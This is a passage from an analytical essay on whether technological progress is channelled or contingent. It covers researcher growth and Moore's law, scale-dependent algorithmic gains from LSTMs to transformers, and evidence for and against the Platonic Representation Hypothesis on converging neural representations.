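Economists have an equation for the effect of research on progress, and it can be used to estimate what would have happened to chips with a constant staff. Its usual form goes back to Jones (1995), one of the economists who later measured the research behind Moore's law. He pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while economic growth had stayed about the same, which contradicted theories in which more researchers meant faster growth. The equation that resulted is

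(dA/dt)/A = α S A^(−β)

A is the level of knowledge or, for chips, the number of transistors. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A. S is research effort, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises. If β is zero, constant research effort can keep the number of transistors doubling at a steady rate indefinitely. If β is positive, growth slows as A rises unless S rises too. For growth to stay steady, S must grow at β times the growth rate of A.

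In the chip industry, effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor counts by about 35%, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the American economy as a whole, so for the same amount of progress, the difficulty of chip research increased much less than that of research in general. The industry needed so many extra researchers because chips had advanced so far.

Now suppose that chips are improving at 35% a year and effort stops growing. Setting A to 1 at that moment and solving the equation with S constant gives

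A(t) = (1 + β × 0.35t)^(1/β) = (1 + 0.07t)^5

| Years since effort stopped growing | Improvement with growing effort | Improvement with constant effort | Time to the next doubling with constant effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 33 times | 14 times | 3.6 years |
| 20 | 1,100 times | 80 times | 5.1 years |
| 40 | 1.2 million times | 790 times | 8.1 years |

If the number of researchers stopped growing, progress would continue, and for the first few years a user might hardly notice the change. But the gap would steadily widen. A constant staff needs about 44 years to make the advance that a growing one makes in 20. On the same figures, a staff kept at its 1971 size would have needed about 275 years to make the improvement that the industry achieved between 1971 and 2014.

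The number 275 comes from the total amount of research. In this equation, A depends only on the total researcher-years so far, so reaching a given chip takes the same total whether a large staff works briefly or a small one works for centuries. This is close to Wright's law, with total research in place of the total number of aircraft built. The equation is also a precise form of the mild channelled view, in which the destination is fixed and effort determines the date. But it assumes a single path of improvement, so it cannot show that different researchers would have followed the same path.

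The calculation leaves out several complications. Doubling the staff in a single year probably less than doubles progress, since some researchers will duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues allowed for this by repeating their estimates with a smaller benefit from extra researchers, and still found that chip research became about 5% less productive each year. The equation also puts no limit on progress, although a transistor can't be smaller than an atom. And it treats research effort as independent of progress in chips, even though better computers have helped engineers design the next generation of chips and could eventually do some of the research.

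A defender of the channelled view could still argue that the growth in effort was itself bound to happen. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies kept paying for more research because better chips had so many uses, and any society that invented the chip might have found the same. This is plausible for the decades after chips became cheap, but less so for the early years, when an integrated circuit cost far more than the ordinary parts it replaced. In the early 1960s, most American integrated circuits went to the Minuteman missile and the Apollo spacecraft, whose builders needed small, light electronics and could afford them. Without the Cold War, the industry would have had to find other customers willing to pay those prices, or wait longer for its costs to fall.

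## From LSTMs to transformers: what drove the efficiency gains in language models

AI developers have benefited from better chips, but they have also found algorithms that get more out of each operation. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that a developer in 2023 needed about 1/22,000 of the compute that 2012 methods would have required for the same result. By comparison, Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement in ten years. Much of the evidence about where the algorithmic gains came from concerns the move from a design called the LSTM to one called the transformer, which developers of language models began in 2017 and 2018.

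### How the two designs work

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make those predictions more accurate.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the long short-term memory network (LSTM) in 1997. It reads a text one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of values as its memory. At each token, it calculates how much of each value to keep, how much new information to add and how much to use for the next prediction. To use information from the top of a page at the bottom, it has to preserve that information through hundreds of updates to the same memory.

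Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. It keeps a record of every earlier token. To make a prediction, it averages these records, weighted by their relevance, an operation called attention. In "the keys to the old cabinet by the window are missing", the model can use "keys" directly to predict the plural verb "are", however many words separate them. A transformer also trains faster than an LSTM on modern chips. The whole passage is known in advance during training, so the chips can process every position at once, whereas an LSTM has to finish one token before it starts the next. But comparing every token with every other takes a lot of computation in long texts.

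### Why the exponent matters

Developers measure a language model's error by its loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The scaling law for loss is

L = E + A C^(−b)

C is the compute used in training. E is the error that no model can remove, since nobody can predict exactly how a sentence will continue. A and the exponent b come from fitting the curve to results. A larger b means the removable error, L − E, falls faster as compute grows.

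In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, better software shifts the curve relating compute to capability, so that the same result takes less compute. If two designs have the same exponent, the shift is the same everywhere. The old design needs (A_old/A_new)^(1/b) times as much compute as the new one, whether the models are tiny or enormous. If the new design has a larger exponent, its advantage grows in proportion to

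C^(b_new/b_old − 1)

where C is the compute that the new design uses.

If the exponent depends only on the data, then designers can only shift the curve. A society that never thought of the transformer would still reach the same loss, but later or with more compute, by a constant factor, as we would expect if progress is channelled by nature. If the exponent also depends on the design, a society that chose badly would fall further behind with every increase in compute, so human choices would matter more as models grew.

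There is a respectable theoretical case that the data determine the scaling exponent. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge, some needed constantly and others very rarely. Suppose the kth most useful piece matters in a share of the text proportional to k^(−(a+1)). A model that has learned the n most useful pieces still makes errors on the rest, whose combined share is roughly proportional to n^(−a). The exponent a depends only on the text. But the argument also requires n to grow with compute at the same rate in every design, and this might not hold for a network that loses track of distant words.

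Early experiments supported the theory. Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu reported in 2017 that changing a model's design shifted the error curve but hardly altered its slope, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues found much the same for machine translation in 2022. Both groups varied the amount of data rather than compute, and the 2017 experiments didn't include transformers. Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol, however, found in 2021 that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs in speech models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) suggested that the same might be true of text.

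### Removing one improvement at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025; the figures below are from a later revision). They first estimated how much compute each small improvement to the transformer saved. They replaced one modern part at a time in a 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3. At that loss, a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200.

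No single change doubled efficiency. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from rescaling the network's internal numbers earlier in each layer. A better way of recording word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and a newer formula inside each layer gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets the size of the training adjustments, made a difference of less than 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. For the refinements made since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55-fold and the measured gain was 1.33-fold. They think the measured gains were smaller because the parts of a modern network suit one another. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so comparing the two engines in a modern car would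 overstate the modern engine's advantage.

This complicates the idea of a fixed list of discoveries. The Adam training rule, for example, helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other rules. Part of what researchers learned after 2017 applied only to transformers, and a field that had settled on a different design would have needed different refinements. But these refinements improved efficiency so little in total that the difference would hardly have mattered.

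### An advantage that grows with scale

The team measured the exponents by training LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. They tested the modern transformer and a "retro" version without four of the later refinements. The table's last column follows from the exponents, since halving the removable error takes 2^(1/b) times as much compute.

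| Design | Exponent b | Compute needed to halve the removable error |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times as much |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times as much |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times as much |

The switch from LSTMs to transformers changed the scaling exponent considerably, while several years of refinements to the transformer barely changed it. To reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, which the team put at 1.9, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. To reach 2.5 above it, the LSTM needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2017 gives a gap of about 77-fold. Each tenfold increase in compute slightly more than doubles the transformer's advantage.

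Gundlach and colleagues treat the two transformers as having the same exponent. The difference of 0.004 is small but larger than the statistical error they report. If it is real, it would roughly double the efficiency gain from the refinements at the scale of 2023 models, though that gain would still be far smaller than the one from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

The other large gain the team identified came from correcting a formula for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. A group at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei published the formula in 2020. Under it, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute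 a developer would have wasted by following the older formula, and the waste grows with scale.

They then extended all these results to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations. The largest models of that year used far more.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correct balance of size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
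| All other changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The gains multiply, so their logarithms add, and each gain's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The two largest changes together account for ln(352 × 3.7)/ln(3,360), or 7.17/8.12, which is 88%. The remaining 2.6-fold gain combines the refinements with a twofold gain from "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues took the twofold figure from other studies and assumed it was the same at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. If either is right, more than 88% of the progress depends on scale.

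### Compute rather than time

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that compute, rather than time, may explain most of the progress that earlier studies measured. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If a company increased its compute at that rate but kept training the same kind of transformer, its methods would appear to become 63% more efficient each year relative to LSTMs, even though they were no better than the previous year's. This is because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute.

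The steady rate of algorithmic progress would then have the same origin as some of the cost curves for aircraft and solar panels. Two things grew together, and plotting progress against time made time look like the cause. The first version of the paper extended the calculation to 2025 and found a 21,400-fold gain. Forethought notes that, on the same figures, a researcher limited to 10¹⁸ operations throughout would have gained only 155-fold, mostly from the switch to transformers. The revised paper puts the whole gain at 10¹⁶ operations at about 20-fold, which is less than the gain from ten years of Moore's law.

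This counts against the strict channelled view, in which progress follows a schedule that people don't set, because efficiency gains that need more compute stop when people stop buying it. It also shows that a smooth curve can come from a very uneven history, with two or three important ideas and many minor ones.

### How far the results can carry

The extrapolation is the weakest part of the study. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments up to roughly 10¹⁷ operations, then extended the curves to about 100,000 times that amount. When they varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two largest changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more reliable than any of the totals. But Kaplan's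 group went wrong in 2020 by extrapolating from small models, so caution is reasonable.

The LSTMs may also have performed worse than they could have, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly anyone has done the same for large LSTMs. For example, a small LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the standard advice to switch off some connections at random during training, and 5.9 without it. On the LSTM's scaling curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues noticed this and used the better setting. But their training method traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens of text, while the transformer could learn from links across all 128 tokens of a passage, and this may have held the LSTM back. Some of the measured difference between the designs could therefore come from the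 greater effort people have put into transformers.

Data also matter. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of 0.154 for transformers trained on different text, divided into tokens differently. This differs from the 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found for transformers by much more than the LSTM's 0.067 does. So the older theory may have been right to stress data and wrong only in claiming that design has no effect.

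The 3,360-fold total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, could explain some of the gap. The 22,000-fold estimate may also be too high. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the models in such surveys aren't a fair sample, because developers who used more compute also tended to use better methods, and that correcting for this might lower the estimate about tenfold.

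### Kaplan's account of recent progress

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, gave what looks like the opposite account in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, though compute may still be the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, that "most" doesn't rule out the company's largest models having used more.

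Kaplan's account does not fit well with the claim about the AI recipe that Amodei, his chief executive, has stated strongly. If powerful systems followed almost automatically from data and computing power, improvements in method should have played only a minor part.

Much of the apparent conflict with Gundlach and colleagues disappears because their study stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow this with extensive reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Kaplan's evidence includes three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost identical pretraining loss, which scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss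 than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Estimates of efficiency gains based on models' overall capabilities are also higher than those based on loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated a gain of about sixfold a year in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), using a scale that combines many tests.

The accounts could differ even if they covered the same models, because there is no unique way to divide credit between two things that strengthen each other. In the measured comparison of LSTMs and transformers, a transformer needs some amount of compute, c, to reach the looser loss level, and an LSTM needs 7.9c. To reach the stricter level, the transformer needs about 27c and the LSTM needs 29 times that, or about 790c. A company that started with an LSTM trained with c and ended with a transformer trained with 27c would therefore have advanced as far as a 790-fold increase in compute would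 have taken it with LSTMs.

| Order of the changes | Gain from the design | Gain from compute | Design's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design first | 7.9-fold | 100-fold | 31% |
| More compute first | 29-fold | 27-fold | 50% |

The company did the same things in both rows. People who credit the progress to the transformer and people who credit it to compute may agree about what happened and differ only in how they account for it.

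How Anthropic calculates its efficiency gains therefore matters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare each new model with what their methods from about a year earlier would have achieved. In his hypothetical example, a company uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to get a result that would have taken 10²⁶ with the old methods, a gain of about 3.3-fold. Testing the new methods with only the previous year's compute gives a gain of 2.5-fold. Growth in compute inflates the measured gain only moderately because the comparison spans about a year. Comparing new models with the LSTMs of 2012 inflates it far more. If Davidson's guess is right, Kaplan's statement probably reflects more than growth in compute. Davidson asks companies to publish the figures that would settle this.

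Some evidence for Kaplan's view comes from a rival company. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), who thinks better prediction is the main source of advances in AI, published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since 2022 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before. Under a single scaling law, steadily growing compute would instead make the loss fall gradually more slowly. If a company's compute had been growing 4.1-fold a year, a sevenfold speedup from compute alone would require growth of 4.1 to the seventh power, or nearly 20,000-fold, a year. Better methods or better data must therefore have caused much of the speedup. However, the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so training on more code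 could have produced part of the improvement.

The most plausible reading is that each account is right about its own period. A big change of design and a great deal of compute explain most of the gains in prediction up to 2023, and many improvements in method have since added to those gains. These improvements also depend on compute, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work (Tadepalli, 2026, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*).

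### Was the transformer a lucky find?

If one design accounts for 72% of the measured progress, this would seem to be the strongest evidence yet for the contingent view. Eight people wrote the paper, and they might have worked on something else.

Forethought argues that somebody would have found the transformer before long, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. A clumsy first attempt on a small computer in 2017 might have looked no better than a well-tuned LSTM, and its inventors might have given up. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, an obvious difference. On this argument, an exponent that depends on design supports the channelled view after all, because a poor design falls further behind as compute grows and so becomes easier to recognise.

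The argument depends on the assumption that compute would have kept growing without the transformer. Companies spent heavily on larger models from 2020 largely because transformers kept improving with size at a price they could afford. With LSTMs, halving the removable error would have taken 31,000 times as much compute instead of 2,400 times, and investors might well have lost interest. Gundlach and colleagues add that some designs may do worse than their rivals with little compute and better with a lot. Researchers who test ideas at small scale first would discard these designs, and nobody would find out that they work better at large scale.

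Earlier work suggests that the transformer's inventors were replaceable, at least by other people in the same field. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had already added attention to recurrent translation systems in 2014. In May 2017, a month before the transformer paper appeared, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that used attention, had no recurrent memory and could train on all the words of a sentence at once. It beat the best LSTM systems of the time. But the Facebook team and the transformer's inventors had read the same papers and used similar chips, so the similarity of their designs is weak evidence of what a separate scientific community would have done.

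Later work has tested whether the transformer was necessary. Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten designs in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2023) and found that they scaled differently, and that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. The original transformer scaled well, which suggests that it was a good choice and that other designs would have been less efficient. Newer designs have come closer to matching it. Albert Gu and Tri Dao's Mamba (2023) has a fixed-size memory like an LSTM's, but updates it in a way that chips can calculate in parallel. In their tests, a Mamba model with about three billion parameters matched transformers twice its size. In 2024, Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, and his colleagues introduced the xLSTM, a revised version that also competes with transformers of similar size.

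In 2024, Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia compared models with eight billion parameters. Mamba did as well as the transformer on many tasks but was worse at copying information from earlier in a text, which attention does directly. A hybrid with attention in only 7% of its layers beat the transformer on all twelve standard tests. Qwen3-Next, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in 2025, used standard attention in only a quarter of its layers. Good language models therefore don't need standard attention in every layer. They do seem to benefit from some way to look back at exact words, and every successful rival to the transformer can be trained in parallel. If there is an attractor here, it's probably this pair of properties rather than the 2017 transformer design.

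The newer designs are not independent evidence, though, because their inventors knew how well transformers worked, borrowed many of their parts and adjusted their own models until these matched transformers. The newer designs show that alternatives were possible, but not that anyone would have reached them without the transformer as a target.

All these designs had to run on the same kind of chip. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware, whatever its other merits. Neural networks existed for decades before they became practical with fast parallel chips, which companies had developed mainly for video games. The transformer suits those chips far better than the LSTM. This may indirectly explain Gundlach and colleagues' results, since a design that trains quickly attracts more researchers,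 who then find better settings for it. It does not explain the results directly, because Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, and an LSTM takes longer on a parallel chip without performing extra operations.

Parallel chips would probably have been developed even without video games, which were an accident of history. By the mid-2000s, engineers could no longer make a single processor much faster without overheating it, so they put more processors side by side. Another society that pushed silicon as far would have met the same limit and had the same reason to prefer methods that do many calculations at once. It is much harder to say whether that society would have arrived at the transformer, something like Mamba, or a design that nobody has tried.

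## Whether different neural networks come to represent the world alike

Two network designs can differ greatly in efficiency, as LSTMs and transformers do, and still learn the same things about the world. If the claim about minds is right, they will, since training should correct whatever mistakes each begins with. Researchers can check part of this by comparing the internal representations of trained networks.

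### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers called the input's representation. The individual numbers usually mean little, and two networks may use lists of different lengths, so comparing their lists number by number doesn't work. The distances between a network's lists are more informative. If the lists for a cat and a dog are close together and the list for a lorry is far from both, the network treats cats and dogs as similar. Two networks can use entirely different numbers and still have the same pattern of distances, just as two maps of the same towns can differ in scale and orientation.

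*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as neural networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn only from images and others only from text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Images and text are like those shadows because the same world produces both.

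Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks might come to represent the world alike. Each task a network must perform constrains its representation, so fewer representations work as the number of tasks grows. Larger networks can express more possible solutions, which makes them more likely to get close to the best one. Training also favours simple solutions, so a large network is unlikely to use its spare capacity for an unusual one.

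*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that Huh and colleagues did not test the argument about tasks experimentally. The preference for simplicity may also depend on how people train networks. Almost all modern networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking their favourites from each generation. These networks had internal representations radically different from those that gradient descent produces. Picbreeder is a toy example, but it suggests that some of the similarity between modern networks comes from their shared training method.

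Huh and colleagues also prove that convergence would happen in a simplified world. Suppose a network learns to give similar representations to observations that tend to occur close together in time. If it learns this perfectly, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the probability that both occur within the same short period, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. Two things that occur together four times as often as they would by chance have a similarity of ln 4, or about 1.4. Suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that no two events produce the same image or the same sentence. The probabilities are then the same for images as for sentences, so a network trained on the images must arrive at the same similarities as one trained on the sentences.

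Real images and sentences do not match one to one. Thousands of photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues accept this, and suggest that two networks will represent the world alike only to the extent that their inputs contain the same information. The argument seems to work for colour. They measured which colours appear near each other in small photographs and which colour words language models represent as similar. Both gave roughly the arrangement of colours found in human perception.

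### Measuring agreement

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues count shared neighbours. For each of n items, they find the k items closest to it in network A and the k closest in network B. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these two sets of neighbours for item i, the score is

(1/n) × Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

which is the average share of neighbours that the two networks have in common. It runs from 0 to 1.

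In the made-up example below, n is 5, k is 2 and each representation is a single number. The image network puts the wolf beside the dog because they look alike. The language network learned from text in which cats, dogs and cars are found on the same streets and wolves in forests.

| Item | Image network | Two nearest | Language network | Two nearest | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | dog, wolf | 0 | dog, car | 1 |
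| Dog | 2 | wolf, cat | 1 | cat, car | 1 |
| Wolf | 3 | dog, cat | 10 | lorry, car | 0 |
| Car | 7 | lorry, wolf | 4 | lorry, dog | 1 |
| Lorry | 9 | car, wolf | 6 | car, wolf | 2 |

The networks share 5 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.5, which is also the average score for two unrelated networks. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two picked at random will include, on average, half of the other network's choices. In general, the score expected by chance is k/(n − 1).

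In their main experiment, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to several kinds of vision network and the images' captions to language models from three families. They set k to 10, which makes the chance score about 0.01. Since every layer of a network has its own representations, they compared all pairs of layers and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely it matched the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP networks, which learn from images and captions together, matched the language models best.

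The scores rose to only 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the models agree strongly but noise obscures it, or agree only weakly and still differ in most of their structure.

They also compared 78 vision networks with one another, using 1,000 photographs of places. Networks that did well on more of 19 visual tests were more alike than the weak ones were. However, 49 of the 78 had the same small design and training objective and differed only in the images they learned from, so the comparison tested the effect of different data more than that of different designs.

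### Larger networks look more alike by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that similarity scores can rise with the size of the networks even if the networks have nothing in common. One reason is width, the length of the list of numbers a network uses to represent each item. Width mainly affects measures that compare all pairs of items, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA). In a very wide network, random lists point in nearly perpendicular directions, so each item resembles itself and hardly anything else. Any two very wide networks share this pattern, which raises their CKA score.

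The effect can be large. If two networks of width d contained only random numbers, their expected CKA on n items would be approximately d/(d + n). Gröger and colleagues examined 204 pairs of networks, with ratios of width to items from 0.19 to 8. Random numbers would give a CKA of about 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Real networks spread information less evenly across their width, so the inflation is smaller, but it still grows as networks get wider.

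Depth has a similar effect, because the score is the best from all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs that could match well by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items in one network, so that a photograph of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They recalculate the score and repeat the process a few hundred times. This gives the range of scores that the same two networks would get if there were no real match between them. If τ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

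(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and anything below τ counts as zero. A raw score of 0.9 falls to 0.5 if τ is 0.8, while a perfect score stays at 1. When the raw score is the best from many pairs of layers, they take the best score from each shuffle too, so that τ allows for luck in the search.

They then repeated the original comparison of images and captions. The table gives the correlation between each measure and the language model's ability.

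| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | overall shape, after rotating one network to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours | which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The correction removed most of the trend in the measures of overall structure but left the trend in shared neighbours almost unchanged. Gröger and colleagues also found that networks that gave an item the same neighbours placed those neighbours at different distances. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods. The Platonic hypothesis implies the Aristotelian one, but networks could give every item the same neighbours and still arrange the whole collection differently.

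### How detailed the agreement is

In a collection of only 1,024 images, the ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the total, and the closest match to a sports car may be the only other vehicle. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million captioned images in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the score for a widely used vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

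With more items, each network finds closer neighbours, but the two networks' neighbours are close in different ways. For a photograph of a car, the vision network's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make seen from another angle. Finding the same ten items among millions is harder for any pair of networks, but this does not explain the drop, because two vision networks or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

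When Koepke and colleagues instead kept each neighbourhood at 1% of the collection as the collection grew, agreement between images and text held steady. They conclude that image and text networks share broad categories but organise the details differently. If so, the "local" agreement that survived the correction for chance is also agreement about broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, which suggests that missing description explains only part of the disagreement.

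Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend had continued, using 55 language models, including many newer ones. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow it. Extending the trend predicted their agreement with the vision network less accurately than assuming that they all had the same average score. The trend partly continued on two older tests that are closer to predicting text. The researchers did not enlarge the vision and language networks together, so agreement might still rise if both improved.

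*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) identified a different problem: the earlier comparison of local and overall structure had changed two things at once. The neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA also depends on how strongly they are related. To separate the two, the researchers built a minimum spanning tree for each network, the shortest set of links that joins all the items without forming a loop, and counted the links that two trees shared. In all 204 pairs of networks, the trees shared more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally rose with the size of the networks.

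Next they required the distances to match. They multiplied each shared link or neighbour by

e^(−|ln(d_A/d_B)|/τ)

where d_A and d_B are the two networks' distances for that pair, adjusted for overall scale, and τ now sets how strict the test is. At a τ of 0.1, a 10% difference in distance reduces the weight to about 0.39. Neighbour scores then fell to 39% of their original value and tree scores to 35%. Some fall was bound to happen, but the link with network size also weakened as the test became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are related, both locally and across the whole collection, and much less on distances.

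The evidence for the whole collection is weaker than it first appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so more than half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. This helps explain why tree scores and neighbour scores correlated at 0.97. You et al. used the same 1,024 images and captions, so the objection about small collections applies to their result too.

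### What the networks agree about

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, July 2026) argues that no similarity score can show what a network represents. It relies on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a certain brain state occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and sometimes when the person sees a horse in bad light. We would normally say the state represents dogs and the horse caused an error. But the state fits "dog, or horse in bad light" just as well, and on that reading it is never wrong. We can't tell from correlation alone which reading is right.

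Networks raise the same difficulty. Two vision networks that group photographs of wolves together may both be detecting wolves, or both detecting the snow behind them, and the neighbour score would be the same either way. Landau and Keren favour theories in which a state's content depends on what the rest of the system uses it for. In the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, such uses can come from learning as well as evolution, so it could apply to AI. Landau and Keren recommend studying which parts of a network use a representation, and for which task.

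Other critics accept that networks are alike but find the Platonic explanation unclear. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that an event in the world isn't a representation, so a representation couldn't converge to it. Even *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", says researchers have not agreed on what networks are converging to.

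These objections count more against the word "reality" in the hypothesis than against the claim about minds. Landau and Keren accept that networks may be converging on a shared statistical model of their data. That would be enough for the claim about minds if the data came from independent sources.

### Data without a human source

Most of the data in these experiments came from people, who wrote the captions, took the photographs and decided what was worth photographing. Image and language networks agree mainly about broad categories, which human habits of naming and photographing would put into both sets of data. Huh and colleagues mention that AI researchers may also choose designs that lead to human-like representations, because they often try to imitate human thinking.

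Training a network only on data with no human source would remove this shared cause. If the network still grouped things as other networks do, human habits could not explain the similarity. Nobody seems to have run a complete test of this kind, but several experiments come close.

*Separating Knowledge and Perception with Procedural Data* (2025) trained vision networks on abstract shapes and textures generated by simple computer programs, then tested whether the networks rated the similarity of pictures as people do. The best network matched people's judgments 82.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and came within 0.9 percentage points of a network trained on real photographs. This is good evidence that networks can learn basic visual similarity without photographs of real things. But people wrote the programs, and judging which pictures look alike requires much less knowledge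 than sorting the world into categories.

Chemical data contain less human description. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most built for molecules, materials or proteins. Some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms as input, and others take a molecule's structure written as a string of characters. Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately had representations closer to those of the best model. Some string-based models also matched the position-based ones better than image and language networks had matched each other in the original study.

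However, the chemical models often shared training data, and it affected them more than their design did. Two models with different designs trained on the same set of materials were more alike than two models with the same design trained on different sets. Shared data can therefore make models alike even when it contains no human language.

Astronomers observe the same objects with independent instruments. Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025), in *The Platonic Universe*, compared how 11 families of networks represented galaxies, using images from several telescopes and spectra, which record the brightness of light at each wavelength. They also tested how well the representations predicted a galaxy's distance, mass and rate of star formation. In networks that did better on these tests, a galaxy's representations from different instruments had more neighbours in common, even between images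 and spectra, which share almost no surface features. Similarity measured by CKA did not show this trend in most comparisons.

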